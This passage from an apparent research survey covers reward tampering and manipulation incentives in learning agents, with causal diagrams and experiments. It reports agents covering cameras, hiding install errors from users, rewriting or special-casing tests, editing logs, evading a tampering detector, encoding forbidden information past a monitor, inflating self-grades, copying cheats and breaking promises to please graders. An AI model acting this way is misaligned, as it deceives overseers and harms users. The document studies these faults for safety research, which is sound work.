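This removes the path from the real data to the reward. The real data now affect the reward only by helping the agent predict the counterfactual data and choose its actions, so the agent's remaining goal for these data is again to make them informative. If the safe policy never visits the fool, the counterfactual data contain only the expert's "diamond". The agent then assigns a value of 0 to asking the fool and collecting a rock, and 0.5 to making two attempts at a diamond, as the TI-unaware and Bayesian agents do.

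The counterfactual agent also has an advantage over the Bayesian one. Its reward model can use the counterfactual answers without correcting for manipulation, because a safe policy doesn't drug anybody or ask leading questions. The agent still needs a likelihood to predict those answers, but Everitt and Hutter expect the agent to be less sensitive to some errors in the likelihood, because Θ* is only an intermediate step in the prediction. For example, relabelling the possible values of Θ* wouldn't change the predicted answers.

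It is difficult to find a policy that is both safe and instructive. Everitt and Hutter suggest training one in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent but below human level. Such a policy may never get into the situations where the agent most needs guidance. Suppose it only pushes a few diamonds around, while the real agent opens a quarry and the user complains about the noise. Under the safe policy, she would have had no noise to complain about. Her complaint may tell the agent something about her wishes, but it changes the reward only if it changes the prediction of what she would have said about a few diamonds. A genuine correction can therefore have no effect on the reward, even if the agent understands it perfectly.

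Everitt and Hutter compare the design to a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people write down their values, hide them in an envelope and have the agent work out what they wrote. The envelope can be mostly hypothetical too. As with the safe policy, the agent can use any evidence it finds, but it can't change the text, and people can't add to it later.

### The cost of computation

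The TI-unaware agent needs to predict only states. The Bayesian agent must also predict people's answers and update its beliefs for each possible set of answers. The counterfactual agent must do the same and then work out how the safe policy would have fared, although Everitt and Hutter estimate that the total computation is similar to that of full Bayesian reasoning. All three algorithms, as written, go through every possible policy. With the four actions in the example of the expert and the fool, there are 16 sequences of two actions but more than a million sequences of ten, and these counts exclude plans that adapt to what the agent hears.

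The problem is harder still if the user is also making choices and neither party sees everything. Emmons and colleagues note that finding the best pair of policies for a user and an assistant is then NEXP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Practical systems will have to approximate, and an approximation may have a bad incentive even if the exact design doesn't.

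Some counterfactuals, however, are easy to produce in practice. For a system that answers questions, Armstrong proposed deciding at random whether anyone reads the answer. If the system earns reward only when nobody does, it has no reason to choose answers for their effect on the reader. The designer gets real examples of what happens when the answer has no influence, so the system doesn't have to simulate them. This works because withholding an answer is easy and harmless. Making a household robot do nothing on randomly chosen days would be more disruptive, and the effects on the user might last into the next day.

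Everitt and Hutter suggest that the best system may combine the TI-unaware, Bayesian and counterfactual agents, letting them vote on what to do or veto one another's plans. This would help where their faults differ. For example, the Bayesian agent could veto the unstoppable diamond process, and the TI-unaware agent would have no reason to support an interrogation because it gains nothing from extra information. But the Bayesian and counterfactual agents both rely on a model of how people's answers reflect their wishes. If they share a mistaken model, they may agree on the wrong plan and outvote the TI-unaware agent.

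## Manipulating the state or the evidence of it

An agent that knows exactly what its user wants and has no reason to falsify the data may still earn reward for diamonds that aren't there. The formula R(S_t; Θ_t) assumes that the reward function evaluates the state directly. In practice it usually receives only a reward input, such as a camera image, which the agent may be able to change without changing what the image is meant to show. This is called input tampering. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also cite a real agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand so that a human viewer thought it was holding the object.

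An agent can also leave the evidence accurate and manipulate the user, whose reactions may be part of the state that earns reward.

### Pictures of diamonds on the camera

An observation function describes how the reward input depends on the world:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t).

Here Θ^O_t, which relates the view to the world, includes whether anything covers the lens. The reward is now R(O_t; Θ_t). If the agent can change Θ^O, it can raise its reward along the path

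A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2,

which passes through neither the data nor the diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter build this into the gridworld in which the agent sees only four tiles. Stepping on one special tile tapes a picture of a diamond over part of the agent's view, and stepping on another adds a picture of a rock. The pictures move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth picture, all of them come off. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area, so the agent gets the most reward by collecting four pictures of diamonds and then going to the goal area.

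Suppose the board holds one diamond and the four visible tiles all lie in the goal area once the agent arrives. Delivering the diamond earns 1 per step. Taping the lens earns 4, although the intended reward is 0. The implemented reward function correctly counts the diamonds it is shown, and nothing is wrong with the data.

Judging plans by the current reward function protects that function from tampering, but it doesn't help here, because the current function also gives the pictures high reward. A designer might apply the same method to observations and have the agent judge its plans by the current observation function. Everitt and Hutter don't propose this because, while the designer can easily give the agent access to the reward program, the relation between the world and a camera image is far more complex and mostly outside the designer's control.

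An agent that holds a photograph up to a camera's lens changes the relation between the image and the number of diamonds in the goal area, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The 2021 revision therefore defines Θ^O by how the observation relates to the features of the state that matter for the task. It offers a loose test based on what the image would show if someone had put one more diamond in the goal area a moment ago. The extra diamond would appear if the lens were clear, but the image would look the same if a photograph were in the way.

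Some changes in this relation are harmless. For example, an agent changes how the image depends on the diamonds when it turns its head. Input tampering therefore means taking the relation outside its intended range, which the designer has to specify.

### One sensor or two

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, tampering has a cost. The agent needs the view to choose its actions, as the path O_t → A_t → R_{t+1} shows. An agent with pictures over all four visible tiles has to find the goal area blind. If we ignore the time it spends on taping, it gains as long as

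4p > 1,

where p is its chance of getting there without seeing. It therefore needs only a better than one-in-four chance, and an agent that remembers the board has no need to see at all. Everitt and Hutter say only that sharing a sensor "somewhat" curtails the incentive.

A separate camera above the goal area removes even this restraint, because the agent can cover the camera and still see where it is going. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces such an experiment, in which the agent can block the monitoring camera with a box, escape the penalty and score twice. This behaviour occurred at a rate of 91.5 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0 per cent under MONA, which trains the agent only for the near term. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action still has an incentive to control the resulting state, the immediate reward and the overseer's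 approval, but none to control later states and rewards.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward function that takes every action and observation so far as input, instead of only the latest image, can take into account how the diamonds got into that image. In the gridworld, it could give a reward only if the agent takes one step up, then one step right, and then stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. An agent that detours to the picture tile would get no reward.

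Everitt and Hutter generalize this. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids input tampering by checking whether the agent has followed that policy. But a designer who could write down the policy could program the agent to follow it directly. A reward function is meant to recognise success and let the agent work out how to achieve it.

A more useful version might record each visit to the picture tile and then count no diamonds until the agent has cleared its lens. This works for tampering the designer has foreseen, but an agent that finds another way to add pictures would still collect the reward unless the history contains some sign of what it did.

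History-based rewards also can't protect the reward function from tampering. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one no longer determines whether it gets reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest combining history-based rewards with the designs that remove the motive to tamper with the function.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Another remedy is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives the example of caring about two dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. Hibbard can judge that they are probably content without seeing them, and watching a film wouldn't change that judgement, because Hibbard knows films are make-believe.

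The agent first infers a model q of its environment from its history h. It then calculates its utility from the hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over the possible sequences of hidden states, z.

Hibbard's main example has three hidden switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. A fixed rule sets s from the previous values of r and v, except that one time in a hundred s takes the opposite value. The agent normally sees s and v, and it earns 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can replace what it sees with anything it chooses, as with Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

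An agent that keeps watching always guesses right, because r copies the last value of s. If the agent blinds itself, it can predict the switches for a while, but it misses the occasional exceptions and its guesses get worse. It gains nothing from false observations. Hibbard proves that this agent does not use the delusion box.

Hibbard points out that the proof covers only this example, not a broad class of agents. The proof also depends on the exceptions to the pattern, because in a fully predictable world an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing more by watching. The designer also has to describe what earns reward before the agent has learned its model. A rule such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the learned model contains something that matches "John Smith" and something that matches his health.

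*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that such a utility function has to depend on the entire history, because the agent infers its model from that history. Belief-based rewards are therefore a kind of history-based reward. Everitt and Hutter also note that a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, but it is shorter and holds everything the agent uses to plan.

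### From a flat claim to a conditional one

In 2019 Everitt and Hutter claimed that agents with belief-based rewards have no incentive to tamper with their input. They drew the diagram from the agent's point of view and made the rewards depend on what the agent believes the states to be. Every path from Θ^O to a reward then runs through one of the agent's own actions, so the agent would change its observations only to get better information.

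They also asked whether the agent might tamper with its beliefs instead, like someone who enters the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine to believe that the world is perfect. They concluded that it would not, because it chooses actions based on its present beliefs about the future. If it can either collect diamonds or make itself believe it has collected them, it predicts that only collecting them will put diamonds in the goal area.

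The same paper acknowledged that the agent's beliefs might be unreadable and that their form might change as it learned. The 2021 revision made these difficulties central. Suppose the agent represents its belief as a pair of numbers, the probability that the diamond is in the goal area and the probability that it isn't, and the reward function returns the first number. An agent that is 90 per cent sure the diamond is there has the belief (0.9, 0.1) and gets a reward of 0.9. After further training, its predictive model might put the two probabilities in the opposite order. The same belief would then be (0.1, 0.9) and get a reward of 0.1, so the agent could get more reward by taking the diamond out of the goal area.

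An agent that foresees such a change has a reason to prevent it, along the path

A_1 → Θ^PM_2 → A_2 → B_3 → R_3,

where Θ^PM is the predictive model and B_3 is the later belief as the present model would represent it. It may therefore resist training that would improve its predictions. A TI-unaware agent, which plans as if its predictive model will never change, has no such reason. The revised claim covers only this second agent, and only if the implemented reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world solely through the agent's choices.

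Even then, the agent only lacks a goal concerning its predictive model. To solve input tampering, the reward function must also be able to tell from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task. If it misreads some beliefs, the agent can earn reward by getting into situations that produce those beliefs. According to the revision, one fact eases this problem somewhat: an agent that leaves its predictive model alone keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs, so people could in principle learn to read the beliefs. Ordinary retraining can still break that relation, and the designer would have to update the reward function along with the model.

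The beliefs must also be about diamonds. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to keep track only of things it may later see. In the gridworld, the agent can clear its lens by adding a fifth picture, so remembering where the real diamonds are helps it predict what will then appear. If the pictures were permanent and covered its whole view, its observations would no longer depend on the diamonds, and training would not encourage it to remember them.

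Many systems have a component that searches for good plans inside a learned model of the world, and it may find plans that score well only because the model is wrong. This common failure looks like belief tampering but has a different cause. Everitt and Hutter consider it less dangerous than the other problems because such plans usually fail when the agent tries them.

### When a person does the observing

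A user who rates an agent's work also relies on partial evidence. If the agent misleads her about what it has done, her honest rating becomes misleading data:

A_1 → S_2 → O^H_2 → D_2 → Θ_3 → R_3,

where O^H is what she sees. The agent hasn't bribed her or asked a leading question. She has reported her real opinion of a false picture.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study how systems that learn from a person's comparisons between pieces of behaviour can manipulate the evidence that person sees. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant left her computer alone or hid a failed installation.

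Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 4 to her, failure −5, and an untouched computer 0. Success produces a visible message. When she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so she values it at −0.5.

| What the assistant does | True value, on average | Value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −0.5 |
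| Tries to install and shows any errors | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries to install and hides any errors | −0.5 | 1.75 |

A system that learns from the user's judgements will try to install the software and hide its failures, although she would be better off if it did nothing. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, in which a system gives up real value to make its good work more visible. They prove that if the state determines what the user sees, a policy that looks best to her but isn't truly best will have at least one of these faults.

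In Lang and colleagues' model, the assistant sees the whole state while the user sees only part of it. Their sensors are separate, so the assistant loses no information by hiding the log. If the user reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaves, she would know how to read an empty log, and the gap between appearance and reality would close. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and propose modelling what the user believes when she sees each kind of evidence. This is sometimes enough to recover what she values, but in other cases several answers fit her feedback equally well.

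An assistant that shares its user's goals can have good reasons to restrict what the user sees, so a designer who forbids this may also prevent helpful behavior. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would tell the user more. Suppose a user asks which of ten versions of a program she can install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her directly, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. Each removal interferes with her observations, but if she knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list tells her more than the full one would.

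In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a user who makes mistakes does slightly better when the assistant gives her less information. She must choose between two settings. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. She picks the better setting more reliably when the difference looks large. With the summary, she always chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and she gets about 3.93 on average under their model of human error. With the manual, she gets about 3.86, because she often errs when the better setting is worth only 1.

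### A reward for smiles

Koen Holtman's objection about the drugged teacher applies even when the evidence is accurate. Let R_s be a reward function that counts the user's smiles, and suppose the learning process settles on it whatever happens:

P(R_s | h_n, ρ) = 1 for every complete history h_n.

The agent can't change what it learns, so the process is uninfluenceable, but it can still get the most reward by injecting the user with a drug that makes her smile. Because the camera isn't covered and the smiles are real, the agent has manipulated the state, which includes the user, rather than the evidence of it.

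The definition of an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee a good reward function, and R_s can be read as simply a bad one. But an assistant's reward function has to depend on its user somehow, and the assistant could produce most of the signs that it has served her well without serving her well. Holtman objects that uninfluenceability doesn't deliver what its name suggests, since it allows a powerful optimiser to earn its reward by manipulating the teacher's mind. Holtman thinks the mathematical route is probably a dead end for this reason, but grants that the property may still be worth having.

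A designer can avoid counting smiles by defining the reward on what happens to the person. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) does this in a small artificial world where people ask for water. Relief means that a thirsty person received clean water, and poisoning means that someone received poisoned water. A report of either doesn't count as the event itself. This removes the reward for a false smile, though contentment would be much harder to define than clean water. Something also still has to detect what happened. Balogh calls it the witness, which may be a sensor or the network that acts as teacher, and treats falsified witnesses as a test of the conditions on which the construction depends. The reward therefore still relies on an input that could be falsified.

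### Giving the user's mind its own node

Holtman proposes separating the teacher's mind, or at least some of its effects, from the rest of the environment in the causal diagram. The designer could then look for agents with no incentive to control the teacher's mind. Holtman would also first constrain the real environment, for example by keeping drugs out of the robot's reach, before turning to the agent's beliefs about that environment.

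With a separate node for the user's mind, the diagram shows the danger as a path from the robot's action through her mind to her smiles. But bringing her coffee also works through her mind, so if the designer removes every path through that node, the robot has no reason to bring it. The diagram has to separate the parts of her mind that the robot may influence from the parts it should leave alone.

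Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to use such a distinction. They call part of the state "delicate" if its reward is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action, and counts the action's other effects as usual.

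Suppose Z records only whether the user is drugged, and the default is to leave her undrugged. The chances of a smile might be as follows:

| Action | Ordinary score | Score with Z held at "not drugged" |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bring coffee | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Give the drug | 1 | 0.1 |

An ordinary agent gives the user the drug, while the path-specific agent brings her coffee. But if Z covered her entire mood, coffee would also score 0.1. Holtman's separation is therefore a necessary first step, but its value depends on which parts of the user's mental state the designer includes in Z.

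With this method, the agent still responds to the delicate part of the state. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

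Several designs for learning agents are special cases of this approach. Scoring plans with the present reward function holds Z at its current value, and the counterfactual agent sets Z to the value a safe policy would have produced. The approach also shares the difficulties of these designs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify the effects the method needs, so the designer has to simulate them or make further assumptions.

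The approach also removes only the motive to manipulate the state. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. The preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. An agent with no motive to change its users is safe only if their preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues note that an example can show that a system is unstable, but that proving stability seems hard.

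An agent can similarly win a supervisor's trust by working well or by controlling what she sees, and both routes pass through her observations. Clark points out that the ordinary test for an incentive can't distinguish the two, because it only checks whether a path exists. Clark instead proposes cutting the path from the agent's conduct to her observations and asking whether the agent would still gain by setting those observations directly. An agent that hides its error messages would still gain, but one that relies on its good work would not.

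An agent can also build trust because it will be useful later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can act only by sending messages to a person who repeatedly makes the same two-way choice. The adviser gives up some reward to build influence, and it builds more when it values the future more. It stops at an influence of 1/3 with a discount factor of 0.6, and at 8/9 with a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, it has almost as much influence as an agent that acts directly. Capping the adviser's influence doesn't remove its incentive to build more if it is still below the cap.

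### Which preferences should count

Holding the user's preferences fixed also requires a choice of which preferences to hold. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. The first one costs 100 by his present standards. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system serves whatever preferences he has at the time, three steps of this earn

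−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

against 0 for leaving him alone. The system therefore converts him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system keeps showing him the theories and draws him back in if he loses interest. A fixed-state version of the path-specific objective would also score the theories by his initial preferences.

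Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show clickbait, which gets a good immediate response but makes users lose trust in its recommendations. A system that considers only the next click shows the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. A longer horizon therefore encourages some kinds of influence and discourages others.

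Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story in such an example, but not the mathematics, may make the same influence seem welcome. Suppose the system offers Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first lesson, but comes to love the piano and is glad of every lesson after that. The numbers and the causal diagram are the same in both cases, so the designer can't use them to decide which change in Bob to allow.

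## Experiments with trained agents that can affect their own reward

A causal diagram shows which strategies would benefit an agent that maximises its reward. A trained system may behave differently, because training can reinforce only the actions the system happens to try. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld, Q-learning agents found the predicted strategies, but the board had only twelve squares. Since 2020, researchers have run similar tests on neural networks, first in simulated rooms and later with language models that write code.

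### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) replaces that channel with two blocks in a 3D environment. The agent reads its reward as the difference between the blocks' positions along one axis. A program sets each new reward by moving the "offset" block and leaving the "base" block in place. The agent can push or throw either block. If it moves the offset block, only the next reading is wrong, because the program then moves that block again. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

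Kumar and colleagues distinguish the true feedback, D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t), from what the agent observes. Here K_t is whatever the agent asks about. The observed feedback is

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),

where the corruption function, c, depends on the new state, including the positions of the blocks. An action can therefore raise the observed feedback along the path A_t → S_{t+1} → D̃_{t+1}, even though the program computed the true feedback correctly.

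In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this environment. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting the large apple ends the episode.

Their remedy combines approval with decoupling. As in MONA, a supervisor scores each action by considering its long-term consequences, so the agent needs to maximise only its next score. To decouple the feedback, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one and asks the supervisor to judge the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the judged action.

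To see why this helps, suppose the agent can pick an apple, which the supervisor scores at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pushing the block also adds 10 to whatever number the blocks hold. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it observes 1 for the apple and 10 for the push, and it learns to push. Now suppose it uses decoupling and pushes with probability p. On average it observes

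- 1 + 10p when it asks about the apple;
- 0 + 10p when it asks about the push.

The apple stays ahead by 1 for any value of p. The causal diagram has no arrow from the judged action to the blocks, so the action gets no credit for moving them.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with decoupling, tampering doesn't change the average policy-gradient update if it adds the same amount to every answer. They acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption break this condition. If a push reversed the sign of the score instead, the average score would be 1 − 2p for the apple and 0 for the push. An agent that already pushed more than half the time would then learn to push even more.

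They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

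The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is probably close to how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The approval figures are for policy-gradient agents. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered the rate from 26 to 12 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and short-term optimisation, rather than from decoupling. An agent with ordinary approval tampered only when its route to the apples passed a block, and then went back to collecting apples. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a human supervisor would do.

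The tampering detector caught every episode in which a separately trained standard agent tampered, but it failed on an agent that trained against it. The penalty left that agent able to move the blocks, and it learned to move each one a little at a time. In 46 per cent of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

### Four ways for a coding agent to pass

Later experiments mostly use language models that write programs, and the parts of the reward process are files and messages. Suppose an agent writes a program that passes seven of the ten visible tests. A grader reads the number of passes from a log. A human reviewer also rates the work, and the ratings train a reward model for later tasks.

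In the simplest graph, the program is the state, the tests and grading code are part of the implemented reward function, the log is the reward input, and the reviewer's ratings are data. The agent can get full marks dishonestly in four ways:

| What the agent does | Path to reward | Passes if someone reruns the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the three failing tests | A → Θ → R | 7 |
| Makes the program return the expected answers to those three tests | A → S → R | 10 |
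| Talks the reviewer into a high rating | A → S → D → Θ → R | 7 |
| Edits the log to show ten passes | A → reward input → R | 7 |

Rerunning the original tests exposes the false result in every case except the second, special-casing. Exposing special-casing requires tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Rewriting the tests is clearly reward tampering if the user supplied them and expected them to stay unchanged. If the user asked the agent to write the tests, they are data the agent is supposed to influence. The designer then needs a further condition, such as that the tests cover the whole request, to define which influence is improper.

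Special-casing is reward gaming in this graph, because the agent leaves the reward process alone and submits a program that does pass the tests. But a designer could also treat the tests as a sensor for whether the program works in general, and in that graph special-casing is input tampering. Everitt and Hutter, in their revised paper, suggest asking whether a camera image would change if someone added a diamond. The corresponding question is whether the test results would change if someone repaired the program's method. A program without special-casing would go from seven passes to ten, while the special-cased one would stay at ten, just as the image from a camera with a photograph over its lens would stay the same if someone added a diamond.

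How to classify persuasion depends on what the rating is used for. If it is used to train a reward model, a misleading argument is feedback tampering. If the rating itself is the reward, the reviewer's opinion is part of the state. If the agent persuades the reviewer with a faked demonstration, it has manipulated what the reviewer observes. A sound argument that one of the tests is wrong can affect the reward through the same causal path, so the path doesn't show whether the agent acted improperly.

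A false log is input tampering if the grader uses it as evidence about the program. But if the log is the work the user asked for, such as a compliance report, a false entry makes the work bad, and a reward function that rewards it is badly specified. Readers of *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, an essay by Alex Turner, discussed a similar case in which a model had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return 0. One reader thought this looked like hacking the reward itself. Another counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but acknowledged that there would be edge cases.

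### Models that write their own tests or grades

Farquhar and colleagues built an experiment around tests that the agent writes itself. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem in plain language and writes ten test cases. It then writes a program, which earns reward according to how many of those tests it passes. Another model scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The tests are data that fix the reward function for the second step:

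A_1 → D_1 → Θ_2 → R_2.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for instance by giving them all the same right answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, which gives the first step no credit for later reward, the model earned less observed reward but did better on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, and both models wrote trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this. MONA would not stop the model from special-casing the tests in the second step, because that takes only one action.

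In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model decides on loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow does so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, by summarising the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

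The path here, A_1 → summary → A_2 → R_2, runs through the model's own later action. So by the rules for reading diagrams, the model's only reason to influence the summary is to make it more informative. The model did this, which was a failure because the designers had forbidden it to use this information.

The behaviour also returned under MONA when the researchers let a frozen model make the loan decision and scored the result, instead of scoring whether the summary looked good. The summary's consequences then affected its immediate reward, so even a short-term optimiser gained by encoding nationality.

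*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) comes closest to testing a single arrow in a causal diagram. Two small language models performed a task and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In the other, the models still gave a grade, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The diagrams for the two conditions differ only in the arrow from the grade to the reward.

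When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model without self-grading reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by 0.92 when the grade affected the reward and by 0.55 when it did not. The causal arrow from grade to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without it.

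The effect was much smaller on tasks with clear-cut answers. When the task was classifying film reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. In arithmetic, the second model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of the sums right, even though its reward no longer depended on getting them right. An agent can therefore lose its incentive to do a task well and still do it fairly well, at least over the 500 rounds of this experiment.

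### Cheating that spreads between agents

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating directly by giving models coding tasks with faulty tests that no honest solution can pass. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Models don't always cheat when an exploit is available, however. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in experiments with supervised training.

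*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied groups of agents using problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Each problem had one test with a wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade agents to modify tests or special-case their inputs, and told them to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

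If we treat acceptance as the reward, the usual cheat, special-casing, follows the path A → S → R in the graph. The record is evidence about the *implemented* reward function because it shows what the system accepts, while the instructions state what the user wants. An accepted cheat therefore shows the agent that the implemented reward function differs from what the user wants.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The label affected how often agents cheated even when the program was the same. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate.

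But cheating spread even when cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission and that a teammate's program supplies a working method. Both explanations may be correct, since the label had an effect and agents also copied rejected cheats.

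The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem if the conversation continued. The new problem's record was empty, but 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also put one cheater into each network of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. The first cheater gains nothing when others copy it, so an analysis of its incentives would not reveal the spread.

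The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted, although cheating would have got its own program accepted too. The models may compare differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

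A model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If R is the rate at which each copy shows the feature, the measure is

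R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f).

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences where they conflict with its users' preferences. The documents have to describe both because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as its users' preferences too.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint, or saved version, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. Neither had received safety training.

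| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when the documents favoured finishing the task. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended on believing that honesty would earn reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced similar results. Across 14 coding tasks, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preferences on details such as quotation marks more closely, while conflicts between other parties changed their behaviour much less.

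The method also detected the effects of tampering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models by rewarding them for passing unit tests, and both had learned to edit the test files (the path A → Θ → R). This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Because the documents never mentioned the exploit, Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

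The researchers acknowledge that the o3 results come from a single training run, and that the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. They chose this indirect method because models can recognise a direct test. When they stated a grader's preference in the prompt, one model sided with the users on the grounds that graders would reward it for this.

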